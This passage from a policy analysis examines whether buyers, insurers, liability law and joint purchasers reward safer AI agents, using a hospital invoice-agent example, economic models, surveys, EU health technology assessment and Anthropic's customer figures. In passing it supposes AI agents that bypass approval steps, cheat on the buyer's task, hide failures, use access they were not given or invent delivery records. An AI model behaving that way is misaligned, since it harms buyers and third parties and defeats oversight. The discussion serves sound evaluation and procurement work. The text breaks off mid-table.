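Where no audit exists, buyers could ask the supplier to put its claim in the contract and refund them if it proves false. A supplier that knows its claim is weak might refuse, which would be useful information. But a supplier that rents its model from another company might refuse only because it does not know whether the claim is true.

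## Which safety improvements buyers will pay for

Once the hospitals in the invoice example know how often each agent misbehaves, they have to decide how much a better-behaved one is worth to them. For any buyer, the sum is:

Net value = benefit − price − checking cost − expected loss to the buyer

The expected loss is the number of failures that get past the buyer's checks multiplied by the buyer's cost per failure. It doesn't include harm to anyone else.

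Suppose the hospitals' agent causes 500 serious failures a year. In a typical one, the agent prepares a payment to the wrong firm and the reviewer approves it. Each failure costs the hospitals £200 to fix and other people £800, mostly because the real supplier has to wait for its money. A safer agent would cause only 100 failures a year, but making it safer costs the seller £150,000 a year, which the seller adds to the price.

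| | Hospitals | Others | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from 400 fewer failures | £80,000 | £320,000 | £400,000 |
| Cost of the improvement | £150,000 | £0 | £150,000 |
| Net result | −£70,000 | +£320,000 | +£250,000 |

The hospitals will refuse the safer agent, although it is worth far more than it costs. If the improvement cost less than £80,000, they would buy it for their own sake, and the suppliers would benefit without paying.

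The hospitals might also buy the safer agent at the full price if it let them spend less time checking invoices. Cutting three minutes (£1.25) from the review of each of the 60,000 invoices would save £75,000 a year. The hospitals' total gain would then be £155,000, just above the price, provided the shorter reviews did not let more failures through. But they would cut the reviews only if they had good evidence that the agent was safer.

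### Who bears the harm

The buyer's share of the harm was a fifth in this example, but it varies widely between kinds of failure.

| Failure | Who bears most of the harm | Does the buyer's self-interest help? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cheats on the buyer's task | The buyer | Yes, if the buyer can detect it |
| The agent leaks the buyer's data | The buyer and the people the data describe | Partly |
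| Somebody uses the model to harm third parties | The victims | Hardly, and it may make things worse |
| People lose control of a powerful system | Potentially everyone | Very little |

A hospital whose AI agent leaks patient records has to investigate, tell the patients and perhaps pay a fine, so it has a reason to pay for better security. But those costs may be much smaller than the harm to a patient whose diagnosis becomes public.

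Misuse is harder to correct through purchasing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of AI used to make intimate images of people without their consent. The psychological and social harm falls on the victim, not on the developer or the user. A user who wants to make such images will prefer a model with weak safeguards. Honest buyers may prefer one too, because they notice safeguards mainly when a model refuses a legitimate request. A value assessment that counted only the buyer's benefits could therefore give the safer model a lower score.

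One hospital would bear only a tiny share of the total harm from losing control of an AI system. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model can cause harm even if its developer never releases it, and that some leading developers, such as Safe Superintelligence Inc., do not prioritize selling to businesses. Customers have little influence over such developers.

Buyers' self-interest may still protect other people indirectly. An invoice agent that bypasses an approval step costs the hospitals money now, and the same behavior in a much more capable system could be dangerous to everyone. If one kind of training reduces both problems, buyers who pay for an invoice agent that follows approval rules also help pay for wider safety. But a developer might train the agent to follow those rules in office work without changing how it behaves elsewhere, and the hospitals would have no reason to object.

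### When competing firms share one developer

Many buyers are firms that build a developer's model into their own products. In October 2026, Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, published a mathematical model of how much such firms and their AI provider would spend on safety if each wanted only to maximise its profit. One provider sells access to several firms that compete for the same customers. The paper's example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots might give unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, which would damage an agency's reputation. The companies act in this order:

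1. The provider decides how much safety training to give its model.
2. Each agency bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each agency decides how much more safety training to give its own chatbot.
4. The agencies compete for customers, each deciding how much to sell.

Each company knows what the others did in the earlier steps and anticipates the later ones. An agency's cost for each unit it sells, before the fee, is:

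Cost = a + b ÷ (k + n^ρ)^β

Here k is the amount of training data the agency uses and n is the amount the provider uses. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data help less with an agency's particular task. The cost of accidents that more training could prevent starts at b and falls with more training at a rate that depends on β. The remaining cost, a, would persist even with a perfectly trained chatbot.

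Each extra training example prevents fewer accidents than the one before, so an agency trains its chatbot up to a target and stops. Suppose the target is 10,000 examples and the provider's training is worth 4,000, so the agency adds 6,000. If the provider raises its contribution to 5,000, the agency adds only 5,000 and the chatbot is no safer. The provider's extra training improves safety only if it takes the model beyond the agency's target. This can happen when the provider has many customers, since one round of training benefits them all.

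Competition leads the agencies to set a higher safety target than the one that would maximise their combined profit. A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and lets it win sales from its rivals. Suppose £1 million of safety training would raise one agency's profits by £1.2 million before the cost of the training, with £500,000 of that coming from its rivals. The agency gains £200,000 overall, but the agencies as a group lose £300,000, so they would all agree to spend less if they could. However, more competitors do not always mean more safety, because each agency then has fewer sales over which to recover the cost of training.

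The provider has the opposite problem, because it pays for all the training but receives only part of the benefit. Suppose it could spend £6 million on training that would save ten agencies £1 million each. If its bargaining power let it collect half of each agency's saving, it would earn £5 million and lose £1 million, so it would not do the training. The agencies would be £4 million better off if they jointly paid the whole bill. But each bargains separately, after the provider has decided what to spend, so their fees would not cover the full cost.

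Tsoy also finds that the provider invests more if it charges a subscription than if it charges per use. A per-use fee raises an agency's cost on every sale, so the agency sells less and there is less profit to share. In an extension of the model with several providers, agencies pay a lower fee because they can switch to a rival, but spending on safety does not change. Likewise, an individual hospital that threatens to leave might get a discount rather than a safer agent, unless it ties the threat to evidence about safety.

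These results come from assumptions about costs and competition, not from data on real companies. In the model, the firms are similar and none drives the others out of business by using AI. The model covers lesser errors that more training data can reduce, and leaves out catastrophes. In its main version, the provider is not liable for accidents and its reputation doesn't suffer from them, so it invests in safety only because it can charge a higher fee for a safer AI system.

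It also assumes that the agencies know how safe the model is when they bargain. Real buyers often don't, and a developer cannot charge extra for safety that its customers cannot see. A trustworthy value assessment could give buyers that knowledge, but it would not increase the provider's share of the benefit, so some worthwhile training would still not happen.

### How a weak minimum standard can backfire

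A buyer could refuse any product below a minimum safety standard instead of paying more for a safer one. In Tsoy's model, a minimum never reduces safety training, whether it applies to the provider or to the firms, although one that is too strict may lead them to give up the product. By contrast, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) find in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that a weak minimum for deployers alone can make the final product less safe. They write about regulators, but a requirement from a large purchaser could have the same effect.

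In the paper's simplest version, a developer makes a model somewhat safe and a deployer then makes it safer. The two share the revenue, which rises with the final level of safety. The table uses one of the paper's cases, in which both companies have the same costs, and assumes they split the revenue equally. Each point of final safety brings in £1,000, and adding x points costs £10 × x².

| | No minimum | Deployer must reach 40 | Developer must reach 50 and deployer 100 |
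|---|---|---|---|
| Points the developer adds | 25 | 0 | 50 |
| Points the deployer adds | 25 | 40 | 50 |
| Final safety | 50 | 40 | 100 |
| Developer's profit | £18,750 | £20,000 | £25,000 |
| Deployer's profit | £18,750 | £4,000 | £25,000 |

Without a minimum, the product reaches 50 points. A minimum of 40 makes it less safe, even though the product already exceeds that level, because the developer knows that the deployer will have to reach 40 even if the developer does no safety work. The developer therefore stops spending on safety and still collects half the revenue. Any minimum between 37.5 and 50 has this effect in this example. A lower minimum changes nothing, and a higher one makes the product safer unless it is so strict that the companies give up.

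Suitable minimums for both companies make the product safer and both companies richer. Without them, each company spends too little on safety because the other receives half of the benefit. The minimums assure each company that the other will also contribute.

Tsoy attributes the disagreement to the earlier model's simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The timing of the bargain probably also matters. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies agree on their shares before the developer does its safety work, so the developer can cut that work without losing its share. In Tsoy's model they bargain afterwards, and a less safe AI model earns a lower fee. This suggests that the hospitals should set requirements for both the developer and the deployer, and that the deployer should see the safety evidence before agreeing on a price with the developer.

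### Whether buyers do pay more for safety

There is little evidence that firms choose safer models or pay more for them. Surveys show firms have become more demanding, but mostly about whether AI is worth the money. Supply Chain Dive reports a survey of 1,169 business decision-makers by G2, a site that publishes reviews of business software. Most of the respondents' companies had stricter requirements for AI-powered software than for other technology. More than two-thirds would pay extra for AI, but only if the seller could show value or higher productivity, and nearly half had changed suppliers to get better AI features.

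In another survey, G2's *Proof Before Premium*, 66% of 558 respondents would accept only a modest premium for AI, and only if the seller justified it. Another 14% would pay more for clearly superior AI, and 14% would reject any premium. The question was about AI in general, so respondents might have taken "superior" to mean faster rather than safer.

In *AI Vendor Race*, written for the consultancy Gartner, Lee (2026) argues that good safeguards also help sellers close AI sales sooner because buyers raise fewer objections. If a sale worth £50,000 a month closes two months sooner, the seller gains £100,000 of revenue without raising its price. Yet Lee reports that technology chief executives rank AI security and risk lowest among their urgent priorities.

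Records of what customers use are better evidence than surveys, because the customers are spending real money. *State of AI* (2026) analysed use of OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models. Many customers paid more for quality, capability or stability, and low prices did not guarantee heavy use. The study suggests that customers will also pay for a "trust advantage", but it did not separate trust from ability. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), which also uses OpenRouter data, warns that these customers are unusually sensitive to price and capability. The data leave out large firms with negotiated contracts, and those firms might care more about safety.

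Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, asked 1,999 American users of AI assistants to choose between hypothetical plans that differed in price and in how they handled data. They valued a promise that no human would review their conversations at $11.20 a month, answers without sponsored content at $6.46, and a promise not to train the model on their conversations at $2.97. For highly sensitive tasks, the value of avoiding human review rose to $15.24.

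The buyer bears these harms, so the results fit the formula, but the results may overstate what people would pay. More than 80% of the users were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. Roughly 60% did not know whether their assistant was trained on what they wrote, and those who did know took more steps to protect themselves. Better information might therefore increase demand for safety as well.

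Buyers' preferences can also conflict with other people's safety. Developers monitor conversations to catch users who misuse a model. Software can do much of this monitoring. A plan that ruled out all human review would protect the buyer's privacy but might make misuse harder to investigate.

Trust seems to affect whether people will buy an AI agent more than how much they will pay for it. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), people who trusted AI more were more likely to say they would pay for an agent, but among those willing to pay, trust was not significantly linked to the amount. If firms behave similarly, a developer with a good safety record would gain customers rather than higher prices. But the study measured people's general trust in AI, which may have little to do with how safe a particular agent is.

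People put more weight on safety as citizens than as buyers. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 14,239 people to choose between proposals for regulating AI. Making safety the objective raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by about 12.5 percentage points, though the effect ranged from 1 to 22 points across countries. A person can support a safety rule and decline to pay for a safer product without contradiction, because a rule makes everyone contribute, while a single purchase does little to protect other people.

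None of these studies offered firms two AI systems of similar ability but different rates of misconduct. Researchers could use Zou's method to ask hospital managers to choose between similarly capable agents with different prices and failure rates, and vary whether the failures harm the hospital or its suppliers. Actual contracts would be more convincing because they would show what firms gave up to get a safer system.

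### Counting harm to others in the assessment

The hospitals could add other people's losses to their formula. The safer agent costs the hospitals £70,000 more than it saves them and prevents 400 failures, so they would buy it if they counted at least £175 of the £800 that each failure costs other people.

But adding a number to the assessment does not give the hospitals more money. They would still spend £70,000 that they could have used to treat patients. A government could reasonably cover the £70,000 because it is responsible for the suppliers as well as the hospitals. A private firm that paid it voluntarily would have higher costs than its competitors.

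The buyer would also need an estimate of the harm. The hospitals can ask suppliers what a late payment costs them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many other harms from AI are spread over many people, appear late or are hard to trace. Any estimate of the harm from loss of control would be little more than a guess. A buyer might do better to refuse any developer that has not passed a suitable audit than to put a price on that risk.

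Counting more harm does not always justify more spending on safety. Tsoy extends his model to include consumer harm that firms do not pay for. More safety training reduces accidents per sale, but it also lowers firms' costs, so they sell more. If most of the harm comes from accidents that training cannot prevent, the extra sales can do more harm than the training prevents.

### Making someone pay for the harm

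Liability law can make buyers bear losses that would otherwise fall on other people. If the hospitals had to compensate suppliers in full, the safer agent would save them £400,000, and they would buy it even if they didn't care about the suppliers. Partial compensation might be enough. If one in four failures led to a successful claim for the full £800, the hospitals would expect to pay £200 per failure, which is more than the £175 needed to justify buying the safer agent. If only one in five did, they would expect to pay £160 and would keep the cheaper agent.

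Victims may find it hard to win even that often. Contract and negligence laws already apply to AI companies, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes their adequacy as uncertain. A victim may be unable to trace the harm to a particular design choice, partly because companies do not publish everything about how they manage risks. Responsibility may also be split among the developer, the company that built the application, the deployer and the user, and a supplier owed £800 is unlikely to pay a lawyer to work all this out.

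In Tsoy's model, moving part of an existing liability from deployers to the developer changes only the fee, even though the developer controls the training. The developer charges the deployers for the liability it takes on. Adding new liability can increase safety spending if training can prevent most of the accidents. Otherwise, it mainly reduces profits, and the companies may spend less on safety. In practice, who is liable could matter more than in the model, because a deployer may be too small to pay or unable to judge the developer's work.

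Some proposals would instead protect developers from lawsuits if they submit to audits. Brundage and colleagues warn that a broad exemption in return for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off. They think an exemption is most justified when a user deliberately misuses a model and even the best practices could not plausibly have prevented the misuse.

Liability also has an upper limit, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. A developer worth £100 billion could lose at most £100 billion whether it caused a £200 billion disaster or a £2 trillion one, so it would have too little reason to prevent the larger one.

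### Insurers that price the risk

An insurer could make safer agents cheaper for buyers by charging lower premiums to those who use them. Suppose the hospitals are fully liable and insure against all losses from the agent. Leaving out the insurer's own costs, a fair premium would be £500,000 a year for the original agent and £100,000 for the safer one. The £400,000 difference would easily justify the safer agent's higher price. If the hospitals are not liable to suppliers, the premiums would be £100,000 and £20,000. The difference would be only the £80,000 they already stood to save, because insurance does not make them liable for suppliers' losses.

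An insurer can still improve a buyer's decision because it sees claims from many customers and can afford to hire experts. OECD's *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* argues that reviewing customers' tests and safeguards would let insurers price policies more accurately, much as car insurers do by considering a driver's record. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* adds that customers seeking lower premiums could help turn good practices into industry standards.

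A premium that ignores the risk gives buyers less reason to pay for safety. If the hospitals paid the same premium whichever agent they used, the insurer would bear the loss from the less safe one, and the hospitals would have even less reason to replace it. According to CSIS, most business liability policies have been assumed to cover AI along with other risks, so many buyers may have paid premiums that didn't depend on how safe their AI was.

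Insurers have begun to change this, mostly by covering less. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan report that the insurer Berkley has added "absolute" AI exclusions, which rule out any claim involving AI, to several kinds of policy. Other insurers are considering basing prices on how well a company controls its use of AI. The law firm Fenwick describes insurers refusing AI risks, raising premiums or quietly excluding AI in the details of renewed policies. An exclusion gives buyers a reason to choose a safer system, because they must bear the uninsured losses themselves, but only if they notice the exclusion and can tell which system is safer.

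A few insurers sell cover designed for AI. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* describes a small market and names its first entrants. Munich Re, which has worked on such products since 2018, pays if a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level or its results are discriminatory. Armilla AI uses more than 500 evaluations of AI systems to help decide what to cover. IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* reports early signs that insurers consider a company's AI practices before offering cover, but suggests that standard methods will take time to develop.

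Insurance works best when customers' losses are largely independent, so that only a few customers claim at a time and everyone's premiums can cover them. If 1,000 hospitals each have a small chance of an unrelated payment error, the insurer can predict total claims fairly well. If they all use the same model and an update introduces a fault, they may all claim in the same week. Insurers may therefore limit or refuse cover for the failures that could do the most damage.

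Brundage and colleagues therefore expect insurance to help mainly with the everyday risks of using AI, and less with the deeply uncertain risks of developing the most advanced models. They see mandatory audits as a safeguard in case market pressure is too weak, including where nobody pays for harm to others. They acknowledge that mandatory audits could also burden developers without a matching gain in safety.

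## Buyers who are fragmented or cannot judge the evidence

A hospital group may want safer AI and be willing to pay for it, but be too small for any seller to notice. Small buyers like this need to act together. Other buyers may be large enough to get whatever evidence they ask for but have nobody who can interpret it, in which case they need someone to judge it for them.

### Fifty buyers and one evaluation

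Suppose 50 hospital groups are considering the same AI agent. A thorough evaluation would cost £500,000 and be worth £40,000 to each group, because it would help the group avoid a bad purchase. No group would pay for the evaluation alone, but it would be worth £2 million to all 50 together. If they split the bill, each would pay £10,000 and come out £30,000 ahead.

But anyone can read a published evaluation, so a group that refuses to contribute gains £40,000 instead of £30,000, and its absence adds only about £200 to each of the other groups' bills. If too many groups do this, which economists call free-riding, the evaluation never happens. At least 13 groups must contribute, because 12 would value the evaluation at only £480,000 between them, less than it would cost.

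The groups could use a conditional pledge, in which each promises £12,500, to be paid only if at least 40 groups sign. Nobody then risks paying for an evaluation that doesn't go ahead, though a group that expects 40 others to sign can still stay out. This works better than letting only contributors see the results, which would exclude groups that could have used them at no extra cost and prevent outsiders from checking them for mistakes. Public hospitals might also have to release the report under freedom of information laws.

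The groups could instead tell the seller to pay for the evaluation. Suppose each group brings the seller £20,000 of profit a year, and the seller expects to keep its customers for three years. If one group refuses to buy without an evaluation, the seller would lose £60,000 by letting it go, which is less than the £500,000 the evaluation would cost. Nine groups would have to refuse before the evaluation paid for itself.

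Refusing to buy also costs the buyer money. If going without the agent costs a group £60,000 a year, holding out for a year to get evidence worth £40,000 leaves it £20,000 worse off. Groups that keep buying avoid this loss and still get the evidence if the seller gives in.

### Why American insurers ask for discounts

Americans get health insurance from many private companies and several public programmes, which largely decide for themselves what to cover. A private insurer that paid for a trial of two rival drugs would bear the whole cost, while its competitors could read the results in a medical journal.

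The insurer might also lose the patients who benefit. Suppose the trial shows which drug prevents more heart attacks after five years. If a fifth of the insurer's members leave each year, only about a third of the original members remain by then, so other insurers would collect most of the savings.

Size does not fully solve this problem. The pharmacy benefit managers that run most insurers' drug plans could exclude drugs from coverage, and they used that power mainly to get larger discounts. A discount benefits only the manager that negotiates it and its clients, while evidence also helps their competitors. A large private buyer of AI would have the same reason to ask for a lower price rather than a better evaluation.

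Medicare has more reason to ask for evidence, because its members usually stay for life. It also has much more power over drugs for diseases of old age, as Biogen found when Medicare restricted coverage of aducanumab. But it cannot decide what private insurers cover. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, a Boston nonprofit, assesses new drugs and publishes the results, which insurers can use but don't have to follow.

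### What European countries pool

The European Union has gone further by requiring its members to share part of the work. Since 12 January 2025, they have jointly assessed new cancer drugs and advanced therapies, such as gene therapies. The scheme added selected high-risk medical devices in 2026. It will extend to drugs for rare diseases in 2028 and to all new drugs in 2030, according to IQWiG's *European health technology assessment*.

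A joint clinical assessment begins with the questions that member states want answered. Each question specifies a group of patients, the new treatment, a comparator and the outcomes to measure. Countries often ask different questions because they use different treatments. A drug standard in Germany may not be publicly funded elsewhere, which makes it a useless comparator there. The countries combine their questions into one list, and the company answers them in a single dossier. Agencies from two countries then assess the evidence together.

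Their report describes how well the drug works compared with each alternative and how certain that finding is, but not whether the benefit is large enough to pay for. National bodies must take the report into account, but each country still decides on added benefit, price and coverage, and can ask for further analyses. In Germany, for instance, the G-BA grades the drug's added benefit.

*Update from the European Commission on the HTA Regulation* (Barbuto, 2026) reports that the countries had started 18 joint assessments by the end of June 2026. One was complete, three had stopped early and 14 were still running. Agencies from 15 countries had led or co-led the work. The pace was well below plan, since the countries had expected to start about 50 drug assessments in 2026 alone, according to CEORL-HNS's *Health technology assessment 2026 work programme adopted*. Two reports on lung cancer drugs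 followed in July, according to pharmaphorum's *The EU Joint Clinical Assessment in practice*. Redacción Médica's *Europa guía su evaluación de tecnologías sanitarias con el foco en medicamentos* (2026) reports that a sixth report, on an ovarian cancer drug, was out by 1 December.

The first report, the European Commission's *Joint Clinical Assessment report on tovorafenib (Ojemda)* (2026), shows how hard it is to satisfy many payers at once. Tovorafenib treats a type of brain tumour in children, and member states asked eight questions about its use in three groups of patients. According to Walker and McCool's *First EU Joint Clinical Assessment report exposes challenges in generating comparative evidence*, the drug's maker, Ipsen, supplied usable comparative evidence for only one question. Ipsen had no comparative evidence on quality of life for any of them.

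Ipsen's main trial had no comparison group, so the assessors set its results aside wherever they could not compare them with another treatment. Ipsen looked for a database of similar patients to compare them with, but the only candidate had too few patients and followed them too briefly. For one question, Ipsen reweighted the patients in its own trial to resemble those in a trial of another treatment. The assessors accepted this analysis but warned of "major uncertainties", because the two sets of patients differed in ways the reweighting could not fully correct. They rejected a similar analysis for another question because the rival drug's trial was available only in conference abstracts, which gave too little detail to check.

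Much of this is due to the disease itself. Olaf Witt, a children's cancer specialist in Heidelberg, told Walker and McCool that randomised trials are often unfeasible with so few patients, and that withholding a promising treatment raises ethical concerns. But indirect evidence is common in the joint system. *EU Joint Clinical Assessment in Oncology* (2026), a review of the system's first 18 months, found that companies proposed indirect comparisons or outside control data in 13 cases, more than half of those reviewed.

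Early joint advice is more likely than these reports to change what companies test, but the countries have little capacity to give it. They completed seven joint consultations that began in 2025 and had started seven more by June 2026. At that rate, most drugs would reach the joint assessment without joint advice.

The reports already reduce some duplicated work. The G-BA has used the tovorafenib report in its own assessment, according to its *Europäische Nutzenbewertung von Arzneimitteln*. Beneluxa (2026), a group of smaller European countries that also negotiates some drug prices jointly, welcomed the first three reports. But some member states are still readier to use them than others, according to *EU HTA in Practice*.

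The hospital groups could divide their work in a similar way. A shared assessor could test whether the invoice agent hides failures or uses access it was not given, since every group needs to know this and the answer should be fairly similar for all of them. Each group could then check how well the agent reads its own suppliers' invoices. If the 50 groups instead sent the assessor eight different lists of questions, they would lose much of the saving.

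### What sellers tell local governments

In 2023 a group of American cities and states tried a cheaper form of cooperation by founding the GovAI Coalition, which now has more than 600 public bodies as members. The coalition wrote a standard form, the AI FactSheet, with 23 open-ended questions about how an AI system works, what data trained it and how well it performs. Sellers must complete the form to join the coalition, which keeps the answers in a public registry.

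The form saves each city from writing its own questions, but it has produced little evidence. For *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 people, nine from sellers and ten from public agencies. Two researchers scored the forms from 1 to 3 on a published scale.

| Topic | What the 39 forms contained |
|---|---|
| Intended use and limits | 16 received the top score |
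| Training data | 22 received the lowest score |
| Performance | 21 gave no results |

Of the 21 forms without performance results, 18 mentioned a way of measuring performance but gave no number. One seller wrote that its data had been "collected with proprietary methods". Another reported 90% accuracy in internal tests but did not describe the tests. If the system answered 18 of 20 questions correctly, its true accuracy could be anywhere from 68% to 99%. With 1,800 of 2,000 correct, the range would be about 89% to 91%. A buyer would also need to know whether the questions resembled those that residents ask.

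The sellers gave several reasons for disclosing so little. Competitors can read the registry, and public records laws may expose whatever a seller tells an agency in writing. One seller called its methods "our edge". Sellers also saw the form as advertising, because it might be the first thing a potential customer reads about them. One reported a 70–90% reduction in the time staff spend writing reports, but that figure does not measure whether the reports are correct.

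Some sellers did not have the information. Many build on a model from a larger developer, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, and cannot see what data it was trained on.

More detail would not have helped every agency. Both sides told the researchers that agencies may lack the expertise to interpret it. A finance specialist in a city of just over 20,000 people wanted to hear only how a system would solve the city's problem, not how it worked. Agencies often relied instead on certificates for security and general management. No comparable certificate covers bias or model behavior, and the coalition's own review checks mainly that the form is complete.

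This also explains why a seller with good results has little reason to publish them. If agencies treated a blank answer as a bad one, as German assessors do, the best sellers would disclose their results to stand out, and the next best would have to follow to avoid looking like the worst. But an agency cannot reward a strong answer if it cannot tell it from a weak one. Most sellers in the study supported more rigorous evaluation, partly because it would set them apart.

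Kuehnert and colleagues still think the forms are useful for starting a conversation. A privacy specialist in a city of more than 750,000 people described a seller that gave imperfect but honest answers because it trusted the city not to use them against it. The city and the seller then worked together to improve the system. An agency can also follow up on a vague answer. If a seller writes that people review the system's output for bias, the agency can ask who they are, how much they review and what they have found.

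The researchers recommend combining the forms with audits, pilots and independent tests, and they advise the coalition against certifying products on the forms alone. Their partnership with the coalition gave them unusual access but might make them sympathetic to its form. Their sample covers only sellers that chose to complete it. The study did not follow any purchase to see whether a better form led to a better choice. A simple improvement would be to replace some open questions with requests for numbers, such as how many cases the seller tested and how many failed, and to ask who chose the cases.

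### A city that could test but could not bargain

San Antonio, Texas, had the expertise that many agencies lack. Over seven years, a city team ran nearly 30 pilots of new technologies, including AI cameras, chatbots for residents and generative AI for purchasing. Royall (2025), who led the team, reports in *Cities Need a New Model for Incentivizing Responsible AI* that image-classification systems had often been trained on data from closed campuses in distant Midwestern cities, and that they failed on San Antonio's streets. The team also found that the software connections to other city systems were often insecure and poorly documented.

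A pilot on the city's own streets could have revealed the camera problem, but a completed form could hardly have done so, because the seller's accuracy figures may have been correct for the campuses. Royall does not report results for individual pilots, so it is unclear from the account how many of the products failed.

The team then wrote requirements for responsible AI into the city's larger purchases. San Antonio could now judge the evidence, but the team soon found that the city lacked the market power to make the requirements work. San Antonio is one of the largest cities in the US, so a smaller city could expect to do worse.

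### How much revenue a buyer could withhold

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offers a rare look at a leading AI developer's customers. The company filed it in October as part of its plan to sell shares to the public and updated the figures in November.

Two unnamed customers each provided 12% of Anthropic's nearly $4.6 billion in revenue in 2025, according to a Reuters story cited in *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026). Some investors guessed they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, two coding tools that offer models from several developers. If so, the customers with the most leverage were deployers that could fairly easily move work to a competing developer.

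Anthropic has since become less dependent on any one customer. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a research firm's profile based partly on the filings, gives these figures:

| Customers | Share of Anthropic's revenue | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Largest single customer | No more than 10% | January–September 2026 |
| Five largest together | About 25% | January–September 2026 |
| Five largest together | 21% | July–September 2026 |
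| More than 11,900 customers worth at least $100,000 each | 74% | Year to September 2026 |
| About 40 million smaller customers | 26% | Year to September 2026 |

So no single buyer could withhold more than a tenth of Anthropic's revenue, and the five largest together could withhold about a quarter. If the five largest also provided a quarter of the revenue over the whole year, the remaining large customers spent about $1.5 million each on average. It would take about 2,400 of them to match 10% of revenue.

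Cities are in an even weaker position. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $80 billion by the end of October. If 600 members of the GovAI Coalition each spent $1 million a year on Anthropic's models, probably far more than most of them do, their combined $600 million would be 0.75% of that revenue. A national government with its own testers and contract rules can ask for more than a city can.

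Developers' rapid growth further weakens buyers' leverage. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose by $15 billion between July and October, or about $5 billion a month. At that pace, it could replace a customer worth 5% of its revenue in less than a month.

But the growth may not last, and Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to computing and other purchases and leases, of which $69.8 billion falls due within a year of September. Its customers can leave at any time. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) emphasises this risk. Many large customers have no long-term contract, and 79% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from usage-based charges, so a customer can cut its spending without cancelling anything. If growth slows, Anthropic will have more reason to listen to a group of customers that threatens to leave.

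Deployers do sometimes change developers when they have a strong enough motive. Spellbook, which makes software for reviewing contracts, shifted much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing product, according to a Forbes report that Sacra cites. Its motive was competition rather than safety.

Anthropic may also be easier to influence than its main competitors. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so OpenAI probably depends less on a few business customers, and Google earns most of its money from advertising.

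The hospitals would have much more influence over a deployer. If all 50 groups used the invoice agent and each processed 60,000 invoices a year at 50p per invoice, they would pay its supplier £1.5 million, or 30% of revenue for a supplier with total revenue of £5 million. If the supplier spent a third of that £1.5 million on Anthropic's models, Anthropic would receive £500,000, less than 0.001% of its revenue. The hospitals could probably make the supplier run tests, keep logs and change to a better-behaved model, but they could not expect Anthropic to retrain its model for them. Larger deployers could expect this, but only if their own customers gave them a reason to ask for it.

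### Joint purchasing, shared assessors and accredited testers

Buyers can combine three remedies, which solve different parts of the problem:

| Remedy | What it solves | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Joint purchasing | A seller can ignore one small buyer | Somebody who can judge the evidence |
| Shared assessor | Each buyer lacks the money or experts for its own evaluation | Buyers who act on the findings |
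| Accredited testers | Buyers cannot tell a sound test from a poor one | An agreed standard for what to test |

Each creates a new body that sellers have reason to influence. Such a body is captured when it starts to serve the industry it is supposed to check.

Royall favours joint purchasing, which American governments already use to buy everything from staplers to cloud computing. Several governments choose a seller through one competition, and others can often buy on the same terms later. A seller that meets the group's standard can sell to many cities at once, which can make an expensive evaluation worthwhile. Members of the GovAI Coalition have begun drafting shared contract terms and looking for products to buy together.

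How a purchasing group is funded affects how strict it can be. Many American groups depend on a fee that sellers pay on each sale. Suppose a group handles £100 million of AI sales a year and charges 1%. If the most popular agent accounts for 40% of sales and fails a safety test, rejecting it could cost the group £400,000 of its £1 million income. The group would have less reason to be lenient if its members paid a fixed subscription. Large sellers could also help to write the standard and add requirements that smaller competitors cannot meet. San Antonio's purchasing rules already favoured large sellers, according to Royall.

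A shared assessor makes better use of scarce experts, because a town that buys one AI system a year cannot fully occupy a specialist who could assess ten. The assessor should publish its findings, but then towns that do not help pay for it can read them too. A national government could avoid this free-riding by funding the assessor from taxes.

The assessor would depend on sellers for much of its information, and its staff might hope to work for them later. Europe's joint system has some protections against this. Agencies from two countries check each other's work, and the people involved must declare their interests. The Commission also publishes the company's dossier and the comments on the draft report. The report does not set a price, so a company gains less by influencing it than by influencing the whole decision. Each country can still reach its own conclusion, although a country without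 experts would struggle to notice a biased report.

Accredited testers are independent laboratories that another body has checked for competence. Governments already rely on them for products such as emergency equipment and water treatment chemicals, but Royall found no equivalent system for AI in 2025. Several laboratories could test more products than one assessor, and a laboratory that tests poorly could lose its accreditation. But if sellers choose and pay the laboratory, strict laboratories may lose business to lenient ones. The purchasing group could prevent this by collecting a fixed fee from each seller and assigning the laboratory itself. It could also send each laboratory an agent with a known fault, such as inventing delivery records, and stop using any laboratory that passes the agent.

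## The US government as a purchaser of AI

Unlike a city or a hospital group, the US federal government employs its own AI testers, writes its own purchasing rules and already buys from the major American developers. Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of procurement law, argues in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (2026) that no ordinary customer has this much power over its suppliers. Officials can turn a preference into a requirement for sellers, often without a new law.

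### Three routes from preference to requirement

Congress can pass a statute that tells agencies what they may buy. This is the most formal and visible route.

The president can instead issue an executive order. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies' spending, then writes guidance, and agencies turn the guidance into contract clauses. Agencies do not have to wait for the general purchasing rules to change, because they can issue a "deviation" from those rules for a whole class of contracts.

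A single agency can also put terms into its own contracts. This is the least visible route, because outsiders would have to infer the policy from thousands of separate purchases.

On any route, the agency can make its preference a pass-or-fail minimum or an advantage in scoring. Suppose an agency is choosing between two AI agents, and only the second has completed a safety review:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
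|---|---|---|
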